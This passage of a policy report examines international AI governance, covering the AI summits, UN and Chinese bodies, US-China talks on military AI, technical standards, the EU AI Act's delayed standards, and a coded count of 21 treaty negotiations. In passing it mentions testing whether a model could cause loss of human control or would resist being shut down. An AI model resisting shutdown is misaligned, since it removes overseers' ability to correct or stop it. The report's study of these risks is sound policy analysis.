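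Manheim agrees with the purpose of such draft treaties but expects them to go nowhere, because governments rarely adopt a complete solution drawn up before talks begin. In reply to a commenter who pointed to MIRI's text, Manheim said it would not determine the contents of any real treaty. That is probably right, but a draft can still be useful because a specific figure, such as sixteen chips, lets people work out how long a cheat would need.

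MIRI calls its draft an "agreement", and some supporters avoid the word "treaty" because American officials associate it with a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States can also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1993 with the North American Free Trade Agreement, which received 61 votes in the Senate, too few for a treaty.

### What governments signed at the AI summits

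Governments have held four summits on AI since 2023. All four ended with texts that are not legally binding, so a government that refused to sign one was not avoiding a legal obligation.

| Summit text | Signed by | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None among those attending |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
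| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | None among the leading AI powers |

At Bletchley, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but they accepted no limit on any model.

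In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and to discuss proposals at the next summit, in Paris. This was the closest any of the summits came to a rule on advanced AI. But the French hosts chose to emphasise investment and the public benefits of AI, and governments adopted no thresholds in Paris. Nobody had argued over whether the thresholds should be binding. If anything, the voluntary form hurt the effort, because it left each host free to change the agenda. A standing body with a mandate might have kept the work going.

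Britain and the United States refused to sign the voluntary Paris statement because of its content, and their complaints were nearly opposite. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation.

A year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which focuses on access to AI, skills and economic growth, and asks for voluntary cooperation. During that summit the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Washington could hold that view and still endorse the declaration because the text imposed almost no obligations. This resembles the pattern Downs and colleagues described, in which an agreement gains members by asking them to change very little.

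### The UN dialogue and the Shanghai organisation

The United Nations has set up a discussion forum and a scientific panel, neither of which has authority to write rules. 王 and 陈 (2026) report in *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* that the General Assembly created the forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as a platform for governments and others, and that it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel of 40 experts presented a report it had written in three months. One member, Song Haitao, told the meeting that developing countries lack the capacity to assess models, audit their safety and write standards.

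Participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Secretary-General, António Guterres, described what "any future agreement" should contain, but no government has a mandate to negotiate one at these sessions. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

The United States opposed even the panel, which can publish reports but cannot bind anyone. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American vote fits Kratsios's objection to any international body having authority over AI better than it fits a fear of legal obligations.

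China chose a more formal instrument. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, but not the United States. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

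*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, as one would expect of a text that creates an intergovernmental organisation. But Xinhua's account mentions no limit on any AI system and no duty to test one. The founding members gave legal force to an institution before they had rules for it to apply. They may add rules later, as Villalobos and Maas would hope, but more than four fifths of the world's governments would have no part in writing them, including the government of the country with most of the leading AI companies.

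Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) argues from that summer's events that the United States and China were moving apart. This was true in public forums, but the two had also begun to talk directly.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the talks as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.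 MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries would establish shared guardrails. The Next Web described Trump's remarks as mainly a procedural signal.

On 20 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments announced that they would create the notification channel and continue the dialogue.

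*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese government uses "AI". Trump prefers "SI" and uses it for AI in general. The governments published separate versions rather than let the difference delay them. Lawyers drafting a treaty would have had to choose one term and define it.

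Meanwhile, Trump said publicly that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is an objection to the rules themselves. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not oblige either government to make its companies use the methods.

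Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same week as the autonomous weapons conference in Geneva. They agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails", and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent described the main result the next day, saying in one sentence that humans should always be involved in "any" military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

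The two halves of that sentence describe different rules. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval would break a rule about "any" decision, but probably not one about "major" actions. "Involved" is also unclear. An officer who sends out a drone in the morning is arguably involved in everything it attacks that afternoon. Delegates in Geneva had spent years on such questions. Trump and Xi left them open and so could announce an understanding after one meeting, but by late November neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

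Lipson's reasons for choosing informality apply here. The leaders did not need legislative approval, and they could keep the agreement apart from their other disputes. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and a Senate debate over a treaty would probably have linked the two issues again. The drawback is that neither government can easily accuse the other of a breach, because it is unclear what would count as one.

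### Was there a rule to displace?

Nobody has identified a rule on advanced AI that governments would have adopted if they had not disagreed about its legal force. The Seoul thresholds came closest, but ministers had agreed only to work on them, and the thresholds lapsed without a dispute over legal form. The two governments set up their incident channel informally, without a public dispute over its legal status.

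Human control over nuclear launches is the best remaining candidate. The United States, Britain and France committed to it in 2022, and Biden and Xi agreed on it in 2024, so four of the five original nuclear powers have accepted the substance. But no government has publicly tried to turn it into a treaty, and Russia has made no similar pledge. The obstacle may be governments' reluctance to admit inspectors to nuclear command systems, which would make this a dispute about verification.

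The American government's objections have followed the content and forum of proposals much more closely than their legal form. It has refused or opposed non-binding initiatives, including the Paris statement and the UN panel, and has accepted informal arrangements with China whose contents it liked. A defender of the displacement claim could answer that fear of a treaty works earlier, by discouraging governments from drafting anything. This is possible, and it would leave few traces.

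Companies may be different because they have already promised to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. A law requiring this would make those promises binding. A firm that praised the voluntary version but opposed the law would be objecting to its legal form. It might also want to keep the freedom to change its thresholds, as OpenAI's 2025 framework allows.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, their officials will have to choose between the words "any" and "major" before it is worth arguing about whether the text is binding.

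## Technical standards as a way round the dispute

Officials who must choose between "any" and "major" could give part of the problem to engineers. A technical committee could specify how long an operator needs to check a target, or how to test whether a human can stop a system in time, without knowing whether its text would become part of a treaty. The fourth premise is that such committees produce usable rules sooner than diplomats do.

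### From proposal to publication

Many international standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Other organisations have their own procedures, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds the same six stages in all of them. At ISO they run as follows:

1. A member proposes a standard, and the committee for that subject votes on whether to accept the project. The vote usually lasts 12 weeks.
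2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's member countries comment on the draft, usually within eight weeks, and can send it back to the working group. A committee in a hurry can skip this stage.
4. ISO allows eight weeks for translation and then sends the draft to all its members. They have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and they consult companies, public agencies and others at home.
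5. Members may vote for another eight weeks on the final text, though committees now skip this vote by default.
6. ISO publishes the standard.

In the fourth stage, an ISO draft passes if at least two thirds of the countries participating in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 30 countries participate in the committee and 60 vote altogether, the draft needs 20 supporters on the committee and can pass with up to 15 votes against. In the CCW, a single party can block a text. ISO also says it works by consensus, but its definition does not require unanimity.

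An ISO planning sheet gives committees at most three years by default to develop a standard, or two on an accelerated track. According to a training course by Standards Norway, ISO's Norwegian member, the shortest path takes nine months, for projects that go straight to the vote of all members. On the ordinary path, the votes and translation alone take 40 weeks, even if the experts agree on the text immediately.

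### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO cannot make anyone follow its standards, but legislators and judges can later give them legal force in several ways.

A legislature can require people to follow a named standard. Most American states do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes and revises every three years. If the law names a particular edition, legislators know what they are making compulsory, but if it refers to whichever edition is current, the association can change the law without a legislative vote.

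When the European Union wants a standard to cover a legal requirement, the European Commission usually asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write it. The Commission checks the finished text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirement. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications could follow an accuracy standard, or it could choose its own method and persuade the regulator that the result was appropriate. The standard stays voluntary, but most companies would rather follow it than have to persuade the regulator. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law.

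Trade law can have a similar effect between states. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 the EU lost a case over this rule to Peru. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of canned fish, but an international food standard, which experts had written as a voluntary one, let traders sell other species, including one that Peru exported, under names such as "Pacific sardines".

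Governments that write a standard first therefore still leave its legal form undecided, but each legislature or court can settle that separately, without the consensus that the CCW's parties could not reach.

### The seismologists who started twenty years early

In July 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to study whether governments could detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed that tests in the air or the sea were easy to find. A well-buried explosion can be detected at a distance only by its seismic waves, which observers may confuse with an earthquake's. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal for 160 to 170 monitoring posts. These would have identified nine in ten earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet scientists expected about 20 of these unidentified earthquakes a year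 and the Americans about 100. The dispute over inspections later prevented a complete ban, as Fearon described, and governments never built the network.

Some of the technical claims were unreliable too. After the first fully contained underground test, in September 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that nobody had detected the signal more than 400 kilometres away. Seismologists protested, and the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres.

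By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but the superpowers were little closer to a complete ban. After a meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional conferences would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The group had to specify a network of stations, the centres that would analyse their data and the means of sending the data, but it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

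The group's design had two levels. Each station would routinely report the time and strength of every signal, and would send the full recording only when somebody asked for it. The group then tried the system out in three worldwide tests, mostly on natural earthquakes:

- In 1984 stations exchanged the short reports, mainly over the communications network of the world's weather services.
- In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, and up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them.
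- From January 1995 to February 2000 more than 50 countries supplied data, stations or staff to a single prototype centre in Arlington. It drew on over 200 facilities and catalogued 99,212 events.

Governments opened negotiations on a nuclear test ban only in 1994, according to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty. According to *Cheaters beware* (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002), the talks took almost three years, and verification was still politically sensitive. But the diplomats had a working prototype to discuss. The treaty provides for a monitoring system of 321 stations, and by early 2002 engineers had transferred the prototype's software to the permanent centre in Vienna.

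In August 1996 India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, because the text did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm. Seismological research could not have resolved that objection. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September.

VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the Group of Scientific Experts with keeping the idea of a nuclear test ban alive when few governments wanted one. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that scientists can prepare the ground before negotiations, even if governments have not committed to negotiate. He also thought the group's link to an official conference had persuaded governments to pay for seismic stations and technical tests. VERTIC, a British verification organisation, was promoting a similar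 group on nuclear disarmament, so it had a reason to emphasise the successes. Brazil and Norway have since proposed such a group. According to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, their officials stressed that it would be neither a substitute for disarmament nor a prerequisite for it.

There is little sign that the seismologists brought the ban forward. They had worked for eighteen years by the time negotiations opened, after the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had stopped testing. Their work probably shortened the talks, and it removed a respectable reason for refusing a ban. After the Cold War, researchers compared a Norwegian station's recordings with official lists of American and Soviet tests and found that the station had recorded every one, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

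The treaty has not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, never ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. In June 2026 CTBTO (2026) still described its task as getting the monitoring system ready for "when the Treaty enters into force". Yet the network has been working for years, and its stations have recorded all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The network's record is better evidence for the fourth premise than the treaty's date, because governments got a useful monitoring system that did not depend on the ban becoming law.

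### Tanker equipment and tanker discharges

The seismologists worked out how to check compliance with a rule before governments had agreed on it. For shipping, governments wrote two sets of rules against the same pollution, and compliance with one proved far easier to check.

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker used to rinse its tanks with seawater and pump the mixture overboard, which released an average of about 300 tons of oil per voyage. In 1969 governments agreed to limit the discharge to one fifteen-thousandth of a tanker's cargo capacity per voyage, or less than seven tons for a ship that carries 100,000 tons. The limit took effect in 1978. In 1973 and 1978 governments also agreed to require owners to fit separate tanks for ballast water, machines that wash the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both, depending on the ship's age.

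The political scientist Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compares how well tankers obeyed the discharge limit and the equipment rules. Mitchell had reason to expect worse compliance with the equipment rules. Governments had adopted the discharge limit unanimously, and the industry preferred it because careful crews could meet it cheaply. Separate ballast tanks cost $5 million per ship, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). They also added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, whereas careful handling of the waste oil could save $17,000. In 1978 an analyst predicted that compliance with the ballast-tank rule would be "negligible".

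| | Discharge limit | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to break the rule in a 30-year life | About 300 | One |
| Who could detect a breach | Inspectors in the ports where tankers load oil | The shipyard, the certifier, the insurer and inspectors in any port |
| Usual penalty | A fine, never above $7,000 on average | Detention in port, or loss of insurance and certificates |
| Record | Average discharges in the 1970s were 3 times the limit for oil companies' ships and 30 times for independent ones | In 1991, 94 percent of large tankers built before 1980 and 98 percent of newer ones had the required equipment |

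Mitchell attributes the difference to how easily others could notice and punish a breach. A captain could discharge oil unseen on any voyage, but an owner could not build a ship without the knowledge of a shipyard, an insurer and a classification society, the private body that certifies ships. Prosecutors dropped about 36 percent of discharge cases in coastal waters for lack of evidence, and Mitchell found no record of any prosecution under the limit of one fifteen-thousandth. Port officials who found equipment missing could hold the ship, which cost its owner several thousand dollars a day. Honest owners also knew that their competitors were paying for the same equipment.

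The discharge surveys cover 1972 to 1977, before the limit took effect, so they show how far tankers were from meeting it rather than how many broke the law. The evidence for later years is weaker because studies in 1981 and 1989 only assumed that half the fleet, and then 15 to 20 percent of it, exceeded the limit. Washing tanks with crude oil saved about $9,000 a voyage, so many owners would have installed the equipment without the rules. Separate ballast tanks brought owners no such benefit, so their adoption is the clearest evidence that the rules changed behaviour.

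Because the discharge limit and the equipment rules were equally binding, Mitchell's study does not compare voluntary standards with treaties. It is a good argument for rules that inspectors can check once, at a point where somebody can stop the ship. The equipment rules were also adopted under political pressure. The United States threatened to impose its own rules on every tanker that entered its ports, and the 1973 conference adopted the requirement for ballast tanks by 30 votes to 7. In that case governments made a technical standard effective by putting it in a treaty.

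### The European standards that arrived late

The AI Act is the largest attempt so far to attach technical standards to a binding law on AI. It places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants, but describes many of them in general terms. The Commission expected standards to supply the detail, and in May 2023, more than a year before the final law appeared, it asked CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025.

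They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026. The first standard, on AI providers' quality management systems, came out that month, 41 months after the request. Work on the other standards continues.

In 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU cited the late standards as one of the reasons. Companies had complained that they could not prepare for duties before the details were written.

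Another reason, apart from the standards, was that many European politicians wanted to lighten the burden on companies. The amendment's supporters spoke of simplification and competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real, because the EU kept heavy demands on high-risk systems and only gave itself more time. If Raposo is right, better standards would have removed one excuse for delaying the law but would not have settled the argument about it.

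The European case counts against the fourth premise. The EU had agreed on both the legal form and the main rules, but the technical work then delayed the rules. When legislators leave the details to a committee, the law is hard to enforce until the committee finishes.

### A code, a certificate and joint tests

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For these the EU used a quicker method, asking independent experts to draft a code of practice. They began with a meeting of nearly a thousand participants at the end of September 2024 and, after three drafts, published the final code on 10 July 2025. The process took a little over nine months but ended more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

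The chairs revised their text after each round of comments, much as the CCW's chair revised the rolling text, but no company or government could veto the code. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires companies to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Companies still set their own limits on acceptable risk, as they did under the Seoul commitments. Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

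The code was produced quickly, and the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a standard. But according to the European Parliament briefing, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The code was also backed by the AI Act, whose duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. Without that law, a company like Meta would have no reason to worry about refusing to sign.

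ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, came out in December 2023, before either the AI Act or the code was finished. Organisations that follow it assess the risks and effects of their AI systems, assign responsibility for them and keep reviewing their own procedures. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the first to obtain certificates, within about a year. Auditors check how an organisation manages AI, not whether a given model is dangerous, so two developers could hold the same certificate while accepting very different risks. European experts wrote their own quality management standard for the AI Act partly because the Act is concerned with harm to the public, while ISO's standard gives organisations considerable freedom to set their own objectives.

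Government testers have moved even faster. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union but not China, formed a network of AI safety institutes. By then the American, British and Singaporean institutes had run the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its command of several languages, and found that apparently minor differences in method affected the results.

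The institutes had run two more exercises by July 2025. In one, they tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards were on average slightly weaker outside English, and people had to check the grades because the AI model that assigned them made mistakes. In the other, the institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and found that testers had to read the record of each step because the final result did not explain why an agent had failed. These findings would help anyone writing a standard, but they concern how to test, and the institutes did not set a pass mark.

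### Committees against a moving target

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI models' "time horizon" on largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes in half of its attempts. The table compares the time that several texts took with how much task length would grow over an equally long period at that rate.

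| Text | Time from start to adoption or publication | Growth in task length over such a period |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 9 months | About 6 times |
| Council of Europe AI treaty, from the decision to make it binding | 23 months | About 80 times |
| ISO standard at the default limit | 36 months | About 1,000 times |
| First European standard for the AI Act | 41 months | About 2,700 times |

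Progress was slower in earlier years, so the last column overstates how much models changed while the Europeans were drafting. It is a better guide for a committee that starts work now. If the best models can do tasks that take a person one working day, then after three years at METR's rate they could do tasks that take about four working years. Few people would count on the trend lasting that long, but even at half the rate the tasks would be 32 times longer.

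By this measure, the fourth premise fails for formal standards. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty in little more than half the time the first European standard took, even though the treaty's negotiators waited months for the Commission. The comparison is slightly unfair to the standards bodies, because the treaty contains no test methods and has not entered into force. The premise holds better for a code led by a few chairs, and for institutes that run tests and publish their findings.

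How quickly a standard goes out of date depends on its contents. A requirement to name the person responsible for an AI system will still make sense in ten years, but a list of tests for dangerous capabilities may be obsolete before a committee has voted on it. Seismologists, by contrast, could spend twenty years improving their instruments because a nuclear explosion in 1996 shook the ground in much the same way as one in 1976.

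### Who chooses the thresholds

Critics of technical standards argue that the engineers who write them make political choices without saying so. In a hypothetical credit-scoring example, a bank's software flags applicants it predicts will default. In each of two groups, 60 percent of those flagged would have defaulted, so the software seems equally reliable for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
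| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, but would have repaid | 40 | 80 |
| Share of good payers refused | 4.4% | 10% |

A reliable payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A. The software therefore passes a standard that requires flags to be equally reliable in both groups, but fails one that requires equal treatment of people who would have repaid. The bank could meet both requirements by flagging only about 89 people in group B, but it would then catch about 53 of that group's 200 defaulters, compared with 60 of the 100 in group A. When the groups default at different rates, no realistic system can make its flags equally reliable, refuse the same share of good payers and catch the same share of defaulters. A committee that chooses one of these measures is deciding what counts as fair, although its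 members may see the choice as a statistical detail.

Defenders of standards can reply that legislators can make the choice first and leave only the measurement to engineers. The test-ban experts more or less worked this way, estimating how small an explosion a network could detect and leaving diplomats to decide how much uncertainty was tolerable. In Europe the Commission checks a standard before giving it legal effect, and governments can object to it. These arrangements are sensible but work only if politicians are willing to decide. If politicians sent the question to a committee because they could not agree, the committee has to settle it or write something vague.

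A related complaint is that companies dominate the committees. Writing a standard takes years of meetings, and few charities or universities can spare an expert for that long. Companies can, and they also employ many of the people who understand the systems. They can influence governments outside the committees too. In the 1960s Shell promoted a cheap way of keeping waste oil on board tankers, and oil companies then persuaded governments to replace a discharge limit that this method could not meet with new limits. A Shell expert claimed that any responsibly run ship could comply, but in the following years independent tankers discharged far more than the new total allowed.

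When the United States later wanted separate ballast tanks on every tanker, the oil industry proposed washing cargo tanks with crude oil as an alternative for existing ships, and the resulting compromise reduced pollution at a lower cost. Excluding companies would therefore deprive standards committees of knowledge they need. The EU pays for consumer, labour and environmental groups to take part in its standards work, so someone in the room can object. But those groups still have far fewer staff than the companies, so the complaint about company influence is largely justified.

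### Immature tests and unwilling rivals

Tests for the most serious dangers from AI are still immature, and a standard could make them look more reliable than they are. The first joint exercise found that the testing method affected results even on general knowledge. It is much harder to measure whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or would resist being shut down. If a dangerous model passed a poor test under an official standard, its developer might release it with more confidence than if there were no standard.

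One possible answer is to follow the seismologists, who published a design before their instruments were perfect, tried it in 1984 with the equipment that countries had, and tested an improved one seven years later. Institutes could do the same with AI tests, calling early versions provisional and replacing them every few months. However, seismologists could practise on natural earthquakes, which are plentiful and resemble what they were looking for. AI testers cannot safely practise on real catastrophes, so they must rely on simulations and exam questions, and nobody can say with much confidence how well these predict real catastrophes.

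A standard also cannot restrain a government or company that refuses to follow it, though the tanker rules offer some hope. Japan and Greece opposed the ballast-tank requirement in 1973, but their tankers carried the equipment like everyone else's, because an uncertified ship could not get insurance or trade freely with rich countries. The European Union could use access to its market in a similar way, and the AI Act already gives it the power to do so.

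But a tanker is useless if it cannot enter a port, whereas a laboratory can use a powerful model without selling it. The AI Act does not apply to systems built solely for military purposes, and it largely exempts research before a model reaches the market. A government that wanted a dangerous system for its own use would lose little by ignoring the standard. North Korea was in that position with nuclear weapons, and the monitoring network detected each of its tests but did not prevent any.

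## How often form blocks rules, and whether voluntary deals come sooner

None of the comparative studies discussed here counts how often a dispute over legal form has blocked rules, and there may be no published figure. Producing one would be hard because a researcher would need to know which rules governments would otherwise have agreed to. The count below is a rough substitute, made for this report by coding known negotiations one by one. It is small enough for readers to check and dispute.

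### A count of twenty-one negotiations

The count covers the talks since 1990 that involved more than two governments and that the sections above describe in some detail, plus the talks on forests. It leaves out domestic laws, technical standards and agreements that only set up an organisation.

The forest talks lasted longest. In 1990 G7 leaders called for a global forest treaty, hoping to have it ready for the 1992 Rio conference. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused. They feared losing control of their forests and doubted that rich countries, which had cleared many of their own, would pay for the restraint they were asking of others. Governments left Rio with binding treaties on climate and biological diversity but only non-binding principles on forests, as Foreign Policy In Focus' *Global Environmental Protection in the 21st Century* recounts.

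From 1995 to 2000 two UN forest bodies agreed on about 270 voluntary proposals for action, but not on whether to negotiate a treaty. By then Malaysia had joined Canada and the European Union in wanting one, while the United States and Brazil opposed it. A new UN Forum on Forests had five years to consider a "legal framework" but reached no decision in 2005. Two years later governments adopted a voluntary instrument. European governments began work on their own binding treaty in 2011 but could not adopt it in 2015, when a few points were still unsettled, including which organisation would run it. The UN forum renewed its voluntary arrangement the same year.

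Each negotiation has one of five codes:

- **Displaced:** an argument over form held up the rules, and no serious quarrel over substance can explain the delay.
- **Proxy:** governments argued over form, but would have been just as stuck if they had settled it.
- **Both:** the argument over form did some damage of its own, alongside a serious quarrel over substance.
- **Neither:** no argument over form noticeably held up the rules, whether or not governments went on to agree them.
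- **Unclear:** the record is too thin to tell.

An asterisk marks the codes that another person might reasonably change.

| Negotiation | Legal form at the start | Sessions lost to form? | Rules adopted? | Serious quarrel over substance? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space weapons treaty, from 2008 | Contested | Yes | No | Yes | Proxy |
| European space code, 2007–2015 | Voluntary | No | No | Yes | Neither* |
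| Cyber security, from 2004 | Contested | Yes | Yes, voluntary | Yes | Proxy |
| Biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001 | Binding | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| Biological weapons verification, from 2022 | Open | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Both* |
| Autonomous weapons, from 2014 | Open | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Both* |
| Mines other than anti-personnel mines, 2001–2006 | Open | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear* |
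| Explosive remnants of war, 2002–2003 | Open | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| Tracing of small arms, 2003–2005 | Open | No | Yes, voluntary | No | Neither |
| Landmine ban, 1996–1997 | Binding | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2007–2008 | Binding | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| CCW draft on cluster munitions, 2007–2011 | Open | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| Nuclear test ban, 1994–1996 | Binding | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
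| Climate convention, 1991–1992 | Open for targets | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear* |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1995–1997 | Open for targets | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Copenhagen, 2007–2009 | Open | Yes | No | Yes | Proxy |
| Paris Agreement, 2011–2015 | Open | Briefly | Yes | Yes | Neither* |
| Forests, 1990–2015 | Contested | Yes | Yes, voluntary | Yes | Both* |
| Plastics, from 2022 | Binding | No | Not yet | Yes | Neither |
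| Council of Europe AI treaty, 2022–2024 | Binding | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Voluntary | No | General statements only | Yes | Neither |

None of the 21 negotiations is a clear case of displacement. In three (14 percent), the dispute over form did some damage of its own, but governments also disagreed over substance. In another three, it was a proxy for a disagreement over substance, and in thirteen it hardly mattered.

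The forest talks come closest to a case where legal form itself was the obstacle, because governments accepted in a voluntary text much of what they would not put in a treaty. But they also fought over money throughout, and Malaysia's change of sides suggests that its objection had never been to treaties as such. In the autonomous weapons talks, leaving the legal form open won over Türkiye but not Russia. Delegates on biological weapons have lost time over the words "legally-binding", but would still disagree about scope without those words.

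The next table recodes the seven doubtful cases, first against the displacement claim and then in its favour.

| Code | As coded | Against the claim | In its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Proxy | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Unclear | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Legal form could thus have done independent damage in anywhere from none to a third of the talks. Reaching a third requires counting the European space code, which lost time because it had no forum, and the Paris talks, because the Durban conference ran over time. It also requires assuming that form did damage in the two cases with thin records.

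Disputes over substance predict failure much better than disputes over form. All ten negotiations that had not adopted rules by early December 2026 had a serious dispute over substance, but so did seven of the eleven that succeeded. Such disputes therefore often delay an agreement without preventing it. Leaving form open seems to have made little difference. Governments adopted rules in seven of the thirteen talks that began with form open or contested, and in four of the eight that began with it settled.

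These shares are probably too high, because diplomats, journalists and scholars tend to write about talks that fail publicly, and the literature on legal form concentrates on talks in which somebody fought over it. The choice of form is usually routine. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) cites an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, who said that the agency emails a draft non-binding agreement to the State Department, which approves it or asks for a change such as replacing "shall" with "intend to". Including thousands of such agreements in the denominator would bring the shares close to zero, though a memorandum between two regulators is a poor guide to arms control.

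The data are also biased in the other direction. Talks that never began because a government feared they would end in a treaty left no sessions to code, and nobody knows how many such talks there were.

### Is a voluntary deal quicker to reach?

A deal takes time to negotiate and then time to bring into effect, and voluntary deals are clearly faster at the second stage. The tracing instrument applied as soon as the General Assembly adopted it, whereas the landmine treaty took about 17 months to enter into force, the cluster munitions treaty 26 months and the Kyoto Protocol more than seven years. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

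The count does not show the same advantage for voluntary texts in drafting. Governments took about 18 months to agree on the voluntary tracing instrument, eleven years for the cyber norms and seventeen for the forest instrument. They finished the binding treaties on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions in eleven to fifteen months. Because the subjects differed so much, the comparison shows only that voluntary texts do not always come sooner.

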